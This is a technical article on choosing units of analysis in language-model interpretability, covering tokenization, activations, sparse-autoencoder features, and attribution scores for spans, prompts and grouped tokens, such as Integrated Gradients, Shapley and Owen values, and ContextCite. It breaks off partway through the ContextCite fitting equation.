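# Choosing the unit of analysis when a language model's concepts span many tokens

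## What a unit of analysis is in a language model

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and produces more text, one small piece at a time. Interpretability research tries to explain why a model produced what it did, by finding the parts of the input that mattered or by examining the numbers the network computes. Every such explanation has a unit of analysis, the thing that receives a score, a label or a description. The unit might be one word of the prompt, one number inside the network, or a whole paragraph of the answer. Most of the common tools work on very small units, but much of what people want to understand is larger, such as a name, a claim, or a plan that runs over a page of output.

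### Tokens and generation

A token is the piece of text that a model reads or writes in one step. A separate program, the tokenizer, splits text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. Developers usually build that vocabulary before training with a procedure called byte-pair encoding, which merges character sequences that often occur together in some body of text. Common words usually get their own token. Rarer words are split into several, and not where a reader would split them. Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, give the example of "northeastern", which the tokenizer of Meta's Llama-2-7b splits into `_n`, `ort`, `he` and `astern`, where the underscore marks a preceding space. None of the four pieces means north or east. The same tokenizer splits "Hawaii" into two tokens but "hawaii" into four.

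Whole words can have the same problem. You can't work out the meaning of "break a leg" from "break" and "leg", or learn who Neil Young is from "Neil" and "Young". The number of tokens a concept takes also depends on the model. Llama-2-7b has a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens and Llama-3-8b has one of about 128,000, so a word that takes several tokens in Llama-2-7b may take one in Llama-3-8b. A span is a run of consecutive tokens that an analyst treats as one unit, such as a name, a sentence or a turn in a conversation.

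To generate text, a model repeats a single step. It computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary given all the text so far, the software picks one token, and that token joins the end of the text. For a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ made of tokens $y_1$ to $y_T$, the probability of the whole answer is

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens that the model has already written, the generated prefix. This is the ordinary chain rule of probability, so it involves no approximation. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum with one term per token.

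In this formula, each generated token except the last is the predicted output in its own factor and part of the input in every later factor. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, shows why this matters with a translation example. A model receives "The dog is black" and writes "Le chien est noir". When it predicts "noir", its input includes "Le chien est" as well as the English sentence. Those French words help predict "noir", so a method that scores inputs may rightly give them credit. But someone who wants to know where the meaning of "noir" came from is looking for "black". This ambiguity doesn't arise with a classifier, because its single output never returns as input.

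### Layers, positions and activations

The model turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes it through a stack of layers, 32 of them in Llama-2-7b. A token's place in the sequence is called its position. The model has a separate vector, called an activation, for each position at each layer. A twenty-token prompt therefore gives an analyst 640 activations to choose from in a 32-layer model.

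Leaving out a normalisation step, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the work of layer $\ell$ as

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

Here $h_\ell$ holds the activations after the layer, and $h'_\ell$ holds them after attention has been added but before the MLP. Each layer only adds to the existing activations, and researchers call the running total the residual stream. Attention gathers information from the current position and earlier ones, as *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) explains in detail. The MLP, a small feed-forward network, transforms each position on its own.

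It follows that in the phrase "black hole", attention is the only route by which anything about "black" can reach the position of "hole", and nothing travels the other way. It also follows that an activation sits at one position without being about one token. By the middle layers it may carry information from anywhere earlier in the text. (Models appear to assemble many words and names at their last token in this way.)

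After the last layer, a fixed matrix called the unembedding converts the activation at the final position into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The logit lens applies the same matrix at earlier layers. It is the simplest of a family of methods that map an activation inside the model to a ranked list of words. *PatchLens* (2026) explains it to non-experts as the prediction the model would make if it had to produce its output at that layer. It also cautions that a token at the top of the list at layer 10 may drop in the ranking at later layers, and that information the model relies on may never reach the top.

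### From neurons to features

For a long time, the neuron was the obvious unit of analysis inside a network. In a language model, the term usually means one of the values inside an MLP just after its nonlinear function. Researchers hoped that each neuron would respond to one thing. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) traces that hope to the "neuron doctrine" of neuroscience and reports that single neurons turned out to be polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several kinds of thing that a person would see as unrelated. Attention heads, the parallel parts of an attention block, turned out to have the same problem.

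*Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) describes a project that used GPT-4 to describe each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL. A model then tried to predict each neuron's activity from its description alone. Only about 1,000 descriptions scored 0.8 or higher on a scale from 0 to 1. The predicting model may be responsible for some of the low scores, but so few high scores are hard to reconcile with the idea that each neuron represents one concept.

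The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a model stores many more concepts than its activations have dimensions, so concepts must share neurons. Barez and colleagues still treat this as a hypothesis, because neurons can become polysemantic even when there are enough for each concept to have its own. A simpler reason to look beyond single coordinates is that no operation in the residual stream singles out one coordinate over another, so there is no particular reason to expect a concept to line up with any of them.

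Researchers therefore turned to directions in activation space. They take each direction, given by a vector $\phi$, to represent one property. The product $\phi^\top h$ roughly measures how strongly the property is present in an activation $h$, and adding a multiple of $\phi$ to $h$ should push the model's behaviour towards that property. Measuring and steering in this way both work for many concepts but fail for some, which the model seems to represent with curved or multi-dimensional structures.

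One way to find directions is to choose a property and train a linear probe, a simple classifier, on activations labeled for that property. Feucht and colleagues, for instance, trained probes that take the activation at one position and predict a nearby token, such as the one just before it. A probe takes little compute to train, but it measures only the property the analyst chose, and it may pick up information in the activation that doesn't affect the model's answer.

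A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It is a second, smaller network that turns an activation $h$ into a much longer list of numbers $z$, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds the activation from that list. In the standard version, training minimises

$$\|h - D(z)\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1, \qquad z = E(h),$$

where $E$ is the encoder, $D$ the decoder and $\lambda$ the weight on keeping $z$ sparse. Each entry of $z$ has its own direction in the decoder. That direction, together with a description that people or another model write after looking at the texts which activate it most, is a feature. (Barez and colleagues use the word more widely, for any structure in activation space that stands for a concept.) Variants that fix the number of active features commonly allow between 32 and 150 per activation.

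Features are often easier to describe than neurons, but they are not a definitive list of what is in the model. According to Barez and colleagues, sparse autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starting points can find substantially different features. Feldhus and Kopf point to results in which sparse autoencoders did worse than plain linear probes.

Finding information with a probe or a feature does not show that the model uses it, so researchers test this by intervening. In ablation, they remove or replace a unit and measure how the output changes. For an input token $i$, the measure can be simply $f_w(x) - f_w(x_{-i})$, the drop in the probability of output token $w$ when token $i$ is missing. Inside the model, they set an activation, or its component along one direction, to zero or to an average value. In activation patching, they instead replace an activation with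 one from a run on a different prompt. For example, to test whether an activation holds "France", they can overwrite it with the matching activation from a prompt about Italy and see whether the answer changes from Paris to Rome.

When researchers moved from neurons to features, they changed how they divide up an activation but still looked at one position at a time. A standard sparse autoencoder takes in the vector from a single position, so a name that covers four tokens yields four separate lists of active features, and the method does not group them. Earlier research linking directions to linguistic concepts was also limited to single tokens, as Valois, Souza and colleagues (2024) note in *Frame Representation Hypothesis*.

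This restriction persists in later work. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study of Anthropic's Claude models, introduces the Jacobian lens, which ranks the tokens that an activation disposes the model to say, now or later in the text. The lens has one direction per vocabulary token, so the concept "prompt injection" shows up as "prompt" and "injection", and the reader has to notice that they go together. Barez and colleagues observe that most current methods for finding circuits, the sets of internal parts that jointly produce a behaviour, still explain how a model generates one specific token.

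### Four choices in one example

Saying that an explanation works "at the token level" can mean several things, because the word "unit" covers at least four choices. A short example from *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026) illustrates all of them. The prompt describes the boundary around an object with "gravity strong enough to trap light" and ends with "is the". The right answer is "event horizon". To produce it, the model should first infer that the object is a "black hole", a phrase that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer.

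**The explained output** is the token, span or answer whose production the explanation is about. Suppose that "event" and "horizon" are one token each. The chain rule then gives

$$\log p(\text{event horizon} \mid x) = \log p(\text{event} \mid x) + \log p(\text{horizon} \mid x, \text{event}).$$

After "event", a language model can probably predict "horizon" easily, so an explanation of "horizon" alone may point mostly to the word before it. The physics context is more likely to matter when the model predicts "event". But "event" alone isn't a good unit of analysis either, because many other phrases begin with it.

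**The eligible units** are the parts of the input that can receive credit for the output. An analyst could score every token of the prompt or treat "gravity strong enough to trap light" as a single unit. That phrase implies a black hole, but no single word in it does. Deleting only "light" also breaks the sentence, so the resulting change in probability reflects both the lost meaning and the damaged grammar. Deleting the whole phrase avoids dividing the credit among its words, but cannot show which words the inference depended on. When the output being explained is "horizon", the analyst must also decide whether "event", which the model wrote itself, is eligible.

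**The place in the model** is the set of layers, positions and directions that the analyst reads or changes. This is the only one of the four choices that can reveal the unstated "black hole", because scores over input words can't include a phrase that isn't in the input. Gong and colleagues used the Jacobian lens to read an activation at layer 24 of Llama-3.1-8B and found "black" at rank 8. That is a clue, but "black" would fit "black coffee" equally well, and they needed a further method to recover the full phrase. An analyst who wants to remove the concept also has to choose whether to act at one position or at every position after the description, and whether to act along the direction for "black" or along one for the whole phrase.

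**The stretch of generation** is the run of steps that the explanation covers. Two explanations of the same output can cover different stretches. Suppose the model continues its answer, mentions a black hole, and some sentences later writes that nothing can escape from it. An explanation confined to that last step might trace the output to the words "black hole", which are now ordinary input. One that starts from the prompt would also have to cover why the model wrote those words, and would lead back to the gravity and the trapped light.

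Published methods rarely state all four choices. Nguyen asks analysts to declare the score, what they hold fixed, the output, the generation process and the eligible features. This list covers the output, the input and the stretch of generation, but it is meant for scoring inputs and omits places inside the model. Papers on lenses and sparse autoencoders tend to specify layers and positions exactly and leave the other choices unstated. The chosen units can also differ in size within one explanation. An analyst can explain a whole answer by scoring single words, or one token by removing a paragraph.

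Each choice involves a similar trade-off. A small unit is precise but can miss something spread over several tokens or steps, while a large unit can capture it but hide where it came from. Gong and colleagues illustrate the second problem with averaging, which gives the same phrase vector for "black hole" and "hole black" because it ignores the order of the tokens. The result of an analysis may not reveal either error. For example, a ranked list with "black" near the top looks the same whether the model has inferred a black hole or is about to name a colour.

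## Choosing the output to explain: one token, a span or a whole answer

An analyst has to settle the explained output first, because the other choices depend on it. In the translation example, "Le chien est" can receive credit for "noir", but when the output is the whole French sentence, those words are part of what needs explaining. Nguyen calls a full statement of such a question an Attribution Contract. Two of its five parts, the output and the eligible features, correspond to the explained output and the eligible units. The other three are:

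- The score is the number that the method divides among the inputs. It might be a token's probability, its log-probability or its logit, the raw value that the model computes for the token before converting all such values into probabilities.
- The fixed part is text that the model still reads at its real value but that the method does not vary, and so cannot credit.
- The generation process is the order in which the model produces its text.

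The list includes the generation process because some models don't write from left to right. A masked diffusion model starts with a blanked-out answer and fills it in over several rounds. It has no next token, so an analyst might instead ask in which round it settled on "Paris" as the capital of France.

### Three questions about one translation

For ordinary left-to-right models, Nguyen defines three settings.

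| Setting | Output | Score | Held fixed | Eligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local next-token | one token | $\log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ | nothing | prompt and generated prefix |
| Prompt-conditioned token | one token | $\log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ | generated prefix | prompt |
| Span-level prompt | the whole span | $\log p(y_{1:T} \mid x)$ | generated span | prompt |

In the local setting, most of the credit for "noir" goes to "Le chien est". This is correct, but it only shows which parts of the text helped the model predict its next token. In the prompt-conditioned setting, the model still reads "Le chien est", but only the prompt can receive credit, and most of it goes to "black". The span-level score covers all four French words, so "dog" should get credit for helping to produce "chien". The model, prompt, translation and attribution method are the same in all three cases.

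### How much the ranking changes

To measure the effect of these choices, Nguyen used Integrated Gradients, a widely used attribution method. It starts from an uninformative baseline input $x_0$, moves in a straight line to the real input $x$, and adds up the gradient of the score $f$ along the way:

$$A_i = (x_i - x_{0,i}) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(x_0 + \alpha(x - x_0))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha.$$

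For a language model, $x$ is the sequence of embeddings, the vectors that represent the tokens when they enter the network. Nguyen's baseline sets them all to zero. If $f$ is smooth enough, the attributions add up to $f(x) - f(x_0)$, a property called completeness. To hold a token fixed, the analyst uses its real embedding in the baseline too. The embedding then stays constant along the path, so the token's attribution is exactly zero.

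The experiment used OLMoE-1B-7B, a small open model, and 120 questions from the Natural Questions Open dataset, with answers of up to 16 tokens. When every token was eligible, the generated prefix received 29% of the attribution (counting positive and negative scores alike), the question 25% and the system prompt 10%. The other 36% went to the chat template's formatting tokens, much of it to the token that marks the start of the text, which tends to absorb attribution without carrying any content.

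Holding the prefix fixed removed its 29% and also changed the order of the prompt tokens. The Spearman correlation between the two rankings was 0.63, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Only about half of the five highest-ranked prompt tokens stayed the same. So an analyst can't get a prompt-level ranking by running the local version and ignoring the scores on the prefix. The rankings probably differ because the local version fades in the prefix together with the prompt, while the prompt-conditioned version gives the model the complete prefix from the start.

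The choice of score had a similar effect, even for one and the same output token. Rankings based on the logit and the log-probability correlated at 0.57, those based on the logit and the probability at 0.62, and those based on the log-probability and the probability at 0.47. This may seem odd, since a higher probability always means a higher log-probability. But the method works with gradients, and these differ. Writing $\ell_w$ for the logit of token $w$ and $p_w$ for its probability,

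$$\nabla \log p_w = \nabla \ell_w - \sum_v p_v \nabla \ell_v, \qquad \nabla p_w = p_w \nabla \log p_w.$$

Unlike the logit, the log-probability accounts for competing tokens, so an input that raises every logit equally gets no credit. At any one point on the path, the extra factor $p_w$ in the second equation is the same for every input, so it can't change their order there. But $p_w$ varies along the path and is probably tiny near the all-zero baseline. If so, the probability version mostly reflects the part of the path near the real input.

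These correlations come from one method and short answers, mostly on one model. On that model, Integrated Gradients violates completeness by a wide margin, so some of the reordering could be numerical error, though its rankings still beat random ones in deletion tests. I would treat 0.5 to 0.6 as a sign that the choice of score matters, but not as an estimate of how much it matters elsewhere.

*Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) offers three gradient-based scores, which explain a chosen logit, the model's whole distribution over next tokens, or the uncertainty of that distribution. The last two don't refer to a particular token. In tests that removed tokens and measured the effect, they did significantly better than established gradient methods in 10 of 12 combinations of model and dataset. They suit an analyst who wants to know why a model was uncertain about the next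 token, but they explain only a single prediction step.

### The self-attribution fallacy

Nguyen describes someone debugging a summary that contains a fact missing from the source document. This person runs an attribution method on the invented token, with the document and the partly written summary as input. The method assigns most of the credit to the summary's preceding words and little to the document. The person concludes that the document did not contribute to the error and that the model's own text caused it.

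The scores don't support that conclusion, because they measure only what helps predict the next token. The words just before a token nearly always help predict it, even when the content came from somewhere else. Nguyen uses the term "self-attribution fallacy" for the mistake of treating credit on the model's own words as evidence that the prompt didn't matter. To find which part of the document explains the invented fact, the analyst should treat the whole fact as the output, hold the summary up to that point fixed, and assign credit only to the document.

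The two questions also lead to different fixes. High credit on the prefix suggests a problem in how the model generates text, while high credit on a passage of the document suggests that the passage may be ambiguous or misleading. For the second question, an analysis that holds the earlier words of the summary fixed leaves out any influence the document had through those words. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) aims to trace this indirect influence.

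### Building a score for a span

The usual score for a span is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, which by the chain rule is the log-probability of the whole span. Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, use it for outputs of very different lengths, from a multiple-choice answer to an explanation of up to 400 tokens. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) scores a prompt token by the log ratio of the response's probability with and without it. If $x_{-i}$ is the prompt without token $i$, that ratio is also a sum over the response:

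$$\log \frac{p(y \mid x)}{p(y \mid x_{-i})} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left[\log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log p(y_t \mid x_{-i}, y_{<t})\right].$$

Liang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *DeltaTrace*, start from the same sum but mask all the eligible tokens at once and divide the resulting change among them. They run the model on the original and masked prompts, then work backwards through the network. At each operation, they use the change in output per unit of change in input between the two runs, whereas ordinary backpropagation uses the slope at one point. This makes the token scores add up exactly to the change in the span's log-probability. The scores are signed and measured in nats (natural-logarithm units), so an analyst can add them to score a name, a sentence or a passage. The target can be any set of positions in the response, such as the final answer without the reasoning before it.

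All of these methods rescore the response that the model already wrote. They can show that masking a sentence makes that response less likely, but not what the model would have written instead.

Other researchers average over the span. *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (2026) computes an attribution for the logit of each generated token, averages the attributions over all generation steps, and keeps only the scores on the prompt. Cho, Roh and Kim (2026), in *Shared Semantics, Divergent Mechanisms*, subtract the mean logit of the vocabulary from each token's logit before averaging.

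An example with made-up numbers shows how these choices differ. A prompt says that Anna grew up in the capital of Iceland and asks for her home town. The model answers "Reykjavik", which its tokenizer splits into four tokens. The analyst removes the word "Iceland" and rescores the answer.

| Token | Probability with "Iceland" | Probability without it | Drop in log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| `_Rey` | 0.20 | 0.002 | 4.61 |
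| `k` | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.02 |
| `jav` | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| `ik` | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.00 |

With the full prompt, the first token accounts for about 98% of the answer's surprise (its negative log-probability). Once the model has written `_Rey`, the remaining tokens mostly just finish the word. "Iceland" scores 4.63 when we sum over the answer's tokens, 4.61 when we use only the first token, and 1.16 when we take the mean. An analyst who explained only the last token would conclude that "Iceland" didn't matter.

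Within this one answer, the sum and the mean rank the prompt words identically, since the mean is the sum divided by four. Their rankings can differ across answers. Suppose the answer to a similar prompt about Norway is "Oslo", a single token, and removing "Norway" makes it ten times less likely, a drop of 2.30. By the sum, "Iceland" matters twice as much as "Norway", but by the mean only half as much. The mean would also rise from 1.16 to 4.63 if another model gave "Reykjavik" the same probabilities but stored it as one token. For this reason, I think the sum is the better default for names and short answers. The mean is more useful for comparing long texts, where the sum mostly grows with length.

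When the model is almost certain of a token, the gradient of the token's log-probability is close to zero, as the earlier equation implies when $p_w$ approaches 1, but the gradient of its logit can still be large. A mean of logits may therefore give `k`, `jav` and `ik` as much influence on the result as `_Rey`, even though there is almost nothing left to explain about those three tokens. Subtracting the vocabulary's mean logit removes shifts that all tokens share, but it doesn't fix this.

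The first token of a word isn't always the informative one. Llama-2-7b's first token for "northeastern" is `_n`, which fits "northern" and "northwestern" just as well. A clue in the prompt that points east can therefore only show its full effect later in the word.

**Contrast with an alternative.** A score can also compare the answer $a$ with some other answer $b$ that the model might have given:

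$$\log p(a \mid x) - \log p(b \mid x).$$

Nguyen credits Yin and Neubig with showing in 2022 that such contrasts give different and more interpretable attributions than explaining $a$ alone. Let $b$ be "Akureyri", another Icelandic town. Removing "Iceland" makes both towns about a hundred times less likely, so the contrastive score for "Iceland" is close to zero. Removing "capital" halves the probability of "Reykjavik" and quadruples that of "Akureyri", so its contrastive score is $\log 8$, or 2.08. Its plain score is only 0.69, far below that of "Iceland". Both results are right, because "Iceland" explains why the model named an Icelandic town and "capital" explains why it chose Reykjavik over Akureyri.

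The difference in log-probability between two single tokens equals their difference in logits, because the normalising term cancels, so the analyst doesn't have to choose between the two scores. If two spans start with the same tokens, those tokens cancel too. After the spans diverge, each has its own prefix and often its own length, and the analyst again has to choose between the sum and the mean. The result also depends on the alternative the analyst picks, so the analyst has to name it in a contrastive explanation.

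### The first answer token as a proxy

Explaining only the first token of an answer takes little compute, and it works well for an answer like "Reykjavik". Most of what researchers know about its reliability comes from scoring multiple-choice tests, where a common shortcut is to compare the probabilities of "A", "B", "C" and "D" as the first token without having the model write its answer. *My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) compared this shortcut with the written answers of six chat models from the Llama 2 and Mistral families. On opinion-survey questions, the two disagreed in 66.2% of cases for the smallest Llama 2 model and 13.3% for the largest. On MMLU, a test of academic and professional knowledge, the mismatch ranged from 9.0% to 51.4%.

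Refusals caused part of the mismatch, since a model that declines to answer still assigns some probability to each letter. Prompt format also mattered. When the prompt included a sample answer of "C", the first-token method picked "C" about 85% of the time for the largest Llama 2 model, while the written answers were spread more evenly. Average accuracy can hide this mismatch. One Mistral model scored 52.0% by its written answers and 51.2% by first tokens, although the two disagreed on 15.1% of the questions.

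*Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (Cappelletti, Poppi et al., 2025) distinguishes two ways that reading a model's answer from its first token can fail. The response may open with a word that isn't an option, as in "I believe the answer is A". Or it may open with a valid option letter used as an ordinary word, like the article in "A possible answer could be C". The second failure is harder to catch because the first token looks like a valid answer.

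Their remedy is to begin the model's response with a fixed phrase that leads straight into the answer. Over 14 benchmarks, this raised average first-token accuracy by 1.8 to 25.9 percentage points, depending on the model. For Gemma-2-9B, accuracy on MMLU rose from 33.9% to 72.1%, so the plain first-token method had missed most of the model's ability. In Nguyen's terms, the phrase is a prefix that the analyst wrote and holds fixed. However, the explanation is then about an answer in a format that the model might not have produced, and a model that would have refused now has little chance to.

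*Look at the Text* (2024) found that written answers were more robust to prompt changes than first-token answers. The two kinds of answer matched in only one of the models tested, a Mistral model, and there they were about equally robust.

The models in the 2024 tests are old, and larger ones did better even then, so I expect lower mismatch rates from current models given clear instructions. None of these studies measured attributions, but if the first token doesn't indicate the answer, explaining that token can't explain the answer. A safer procedure is to let the model respond in full, find the words that state the answer, and explain those with the words before them held fixed.

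### Extending a one-token method to a span

Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, began with a method for one target token and then extended it. For an input token $i$ and a target token at position $t$, the score is

$$r_{i,t} = m_{i,t}\,(\beta\, c_{i,t} + \gamma\, d_{i,t}).$$

The factor $m_{i,t}$ is the share of attention flow through the network that runs from token $i$ to the target, and these shares add up to 1. The term $c_{i,t}$ measures the curvature of the target's log-probability with respect to the token's embedding, using second derivatives. The term $d_{i,t}$ measures how much the model's whole next-token distribution changes when the analyst masks token $i$. Both weights, $\beta$ and $\gamma$, were 0.5 in the main experiments.

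The argument for second derivatives is that a gradient can be zero where an input still matters. Pramanik and colleagues give the function $\max(0, x_1 + x_2 - 2)$. At the point $(0,0)$ its gradient is zero, but raising $x_1$ to 2.1 changes the output. Integrated Gradients also returns zero if the path runs from $(-1,-1)$ to $(0,0)$. I find this second part of the argument weaker, because the function has the same value at both ends of that path, so Integrated Gradients has no difference to divide among the inputs. The example mainly shows that the baseline matters. Second derivatives wouldn't help here either, since they are also zero at $(0,0)$.

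For a span of $K$ tokens, they take the summed log-probability as the target and add up the one-token scores:

$$r_{i,\text{span}} = \sum_{t \in \text{span}} r_{i,t}.$$

The computation required grows roughly in proportion to $K$. On Span-F1, the measure reported for this setting, HETA averaged 0.81 across four models, compared with 0.63 for ReAgent, the best competing method.

Unlike Liang and colleagues' scores, this sum doesn't break down the span's log-probability. Its terms are all zero or positive, so they can't cancel. If a prompt word makes the first token of a name more likely and the second less likely, a signed method subtracts one effect from the other, while HETA adds two positive amounts. A high HETA score therefore means that a word affected at least one token in the span, but not necessarily that it made the span more likely.

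HETA's main test of alignment with evidence uses only the first answer token. Each of its 2,000 items joins a story passage to a science passage and includes a question about the science, such as where in a plant photosynthesis mainly takes place. The measure is the attribution on the relevant science tokens minus the attribution on the story. HETA scored highest on all four models (on GPT-J, 4.80 against ReAgent's 3.60). But the attributions are supposed to add up to 1 for each passage, which should keep the measure between −1 and 1, so the scale of these scores is unclear. The test also relies on the answer starting with a word like "leaves". If the model opens with "Photosynthesis mainly takes place in", the first token is a poor target for the reasons the multiple-choice studies found.

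### When the choice makes little difference

Cho and colleagues compared four targets within a sampled continuation: the full continuation, its first token, its last token and its first five tokens. For each target, they scored every feature in the prompt by its effect on that target. They used features from transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but are trained to imitate an MLP's computation. They then scaled the highest-scoring features and measured the change in the continuation's average logit.

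For all four targets, strengthening the selected features raised the continuation's logits and suppressing them lowered the logits. The effect was largest for the full-span target, ranging from −0.093 at full suppression to 0.232 at full amplification, and smaller for the single-token and five-token targets. So an analyst who only wants a few features that raise or lower a short answer's logits can probably start from one token and save computation.

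The comparison covers only one 4-billion-parameter model and continuations from 40 contexts. It also measures success by the average over the full continuation, which favours features chosen using that average. Different features can push in the same direction, so the result doesn't show that the four targets would give the same explanation.

Other measurements from the same experiments suggest where a single token stops being a good proxy. Neighbouring tokens in a continuation had similar attributions, but the similarity faded with distance. After about 10 to 13 tokens, depending on the measure, the attributions of two tokens from one continuation were no more alike than those of tokens from different continuations of the same prompt. The model's own text also received as much attribution as the original prompt by about the 25th token, and slightly more by the 30th. Nguyen's 29% came from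 answers of at most 16 tokens and would probably be higher for longer ones.

Admoni and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B to answer commonsense questions and then explain its answers. They ranked the prompt tokens for each output with the same summed score, and the two rankings differed greatly. The average Spearman correlation between them was 0.18 with LIME, a method that masks random sets of tokens and fits a linear model to the effects, and 0.42 with a version of Integrated Gradients. They treat a low correlation as a sign that the explanation relies on different evidence from the answer. Part of the difference between the rankings may be due to length alone, since a long explanation contains many claims and a single sum mixes the evidence for all of them. Scoring each claim as its own span makes more sense for outputs of that size.

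## Choosing which parts of the input receive credit

After choosing an output, the analyst has to decide which units of the input can receive credit for it: subword tokens, words, phrases, sentences or whole passages. Tokens often make poor units, even though they are what the model reads. *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models* (2023), which describes an open-source attribution library, gives the example of a Florida city whose name contains the token "Palm". Removing only "Palm" leaves the name of a city that doesn't exist, and the model's output may change as much because of the odd name as because of the missing information. The library therefore lets users define their own units, such as a person's name, city and occupation.

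### Adding token scores or removing the whole group

An analyst can score a unit of several tokens by scoring each token separately and adding up the scores, or by removing all the tokens at once and measuring the change in the output. The two methods can give very different scores. Suppose a prompt contains a two-token name, and the model can work out the name from either token. Removing one token lowers the log-probability of the answer by 0.1 nats, but removing both lowers it by 2.0. The token scores add up to 0.2, a tenth of the drop from removing the whole name.

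Two tokens can also cancel. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, use the review sentence "Her acting never fails to impress". Masking "never" turns the model's verdict from positive to negative. Say that this lowers the score for a positive review by 3.0, that removing "fails" does the same, and that removing both lowers it by only 0.2, because what is left still sounds mildly positive. Now the sum is thirty times too large. (The numbers in both examples are made up.)

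| | Two-token name | "never fails" |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the first token | 0.1 | 3.0 |
| Remove the second token | 0.1 | 3.0 |
| Sum of the two scores | 0.2 | 6.0 |
| Remove both together | 2.0 | 0.2 |

The general reason is that tokens interact. Let $v(S)$ be the output score when only the units in $S$ remain, and let $N$ be the set of all units. If $D$ is the drop caused by a removal, then for tokens $a$ and $b$

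$$D_{ab} = D_a + D_b - I_{ab}, \qquad I_{ab} = v(N) - v(N \setminus a) - v(N \setminus b) + v(N \setminus \{a,b\}).$$

The interaction $I_{ab}$ is −1.8 for the name and 5.8 for "never fails". *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) calls negative interactions redundant, because the parts are worth less together than the sum of their separate values, and positive ones synergistic. The two scoring methods agree only when the interaction is zero.

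An analyst who wants to know whether the name mattered should remove the whole name. A single-token score measures only that token's effect when the rest of the input, including the rest of the name, is still present.

### Shapley and Owen values

Shapley values, which come from game theory, offer a way to divide credit when units interact. Imagine adding the units to an empty prompt one at a time in a random order. A unit's Shapley value is the average change in the score when it arrives:

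$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus i} w(|S|, n)\,\big[v(S \cup i) - v(S)\big], \qquad w(s, n) = \frac{s!\,(n-s-1)!}{n!}.$$

In the name example, whichever token is added first raises the score by 1.9 and the other raises it by 0.1, so each has a Shapley value of 1.0. In "never fails", whichever token is added first lowers the score by 2.8 and the other raises it by 3.0, so each has a Shapley value of 0.1. In both cases, the two values add up to the effect of removing the pair.

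That agreement can fail when a third unit is involved. Suppose a prompt mentions the same city twice, as "New York" (two tokens) and as "NYC" (one token). Either mention, or both together, raises the answer's score by 2.0, but "New" or "York" alone does nothing. Token-level Shapley values are 1.33 for "NYC" and 0.33 each for "New" and "York". "NYC" gets twice the combined credit of "New" and "York" only because it is a single token, even though both mentions carry the same information. If the analyst treats each mention as a single unit, both get 1.0.

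Owen values keep this equal split and still produce a score for every token. They divide the credit among groups first and then within each group. If token $i$ belongs to group $T$ of size $t$, there are $m$ groups in all, and $Q_R$ contains every token of the groups in $R$, then

$$\Omega_i = \sum_{R \not\ni T} \; \sum_{S \subseteq T \setminus i} w(|R|, m)\, w(|S|, t)\,\big[v(Q_R \cup S \cup i) - v(Q_R \cup S)\big].$$

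This gives "New" and "York" 0.5 each. *Explaining Temporal Graph Predictions With Shapley Values* (2026) explains that the Owen values in a group add up to the Shapley value of the group as a whole.

Owen values also take less computation than Shapley values, because when a token is scored, every group other than its own is either entirely present or entirely absent, as *ShapBPT* (2026) explains for images. Exact Shapley values for 50 tokens need $2^{50}$ model runs, about a thousand trillion. With ten groups of five tokens, exact Owen values need at most $10 \times 2^9 \times 2^5$ runs, or about 164,000. That is still far too many for a large model, so analysts estimate both kinds of value from samples or add further levels of grouping. For text, *SCAR* (2025) takes the groups from a parse tree, so that noun phrases and verb phrases stay together.

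Many published sentence scores are sums of token scores. *TokenShapley* (2025), for example, adds up the Shapley values of a sentence's tokens. The sentence scores still add up to the total for the whole prompt, but as the "New York" case shows, a sentence's score may differ from the one it would have received as a unit.

### ContextCite

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, avoid this problem by removing whole units from the start. Their units, which they call sources, are usually the sentences of a document that the model reads before answering a question. The method has four steps:

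1. Make $n$ altered copies of the document, keeping each sentence with probability ½.
2. Run the model on each copy and record the probability $p$ that it gives to its original answer.
3. Convert each probability to log-odds, $\log \frac{p}{1-p}$, because a linear model can't respect the limits of 0 and 1.
4. Fit a sparse linear model that predicts the log-odds from which sentences were present. Each sentence's weight is its attribution score.

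The fitting procedure is LASSO, which penalises large weights and sets most of them to exactly zero:

$$\hat{w}, \hat{b} = \arg\min_{w,b} \; \frac{1}{2n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \left(\log\tfrac{p_j}{1-p_j} - w^\top v_j - b\right)^2 + \lambda \|w\|_1,$$

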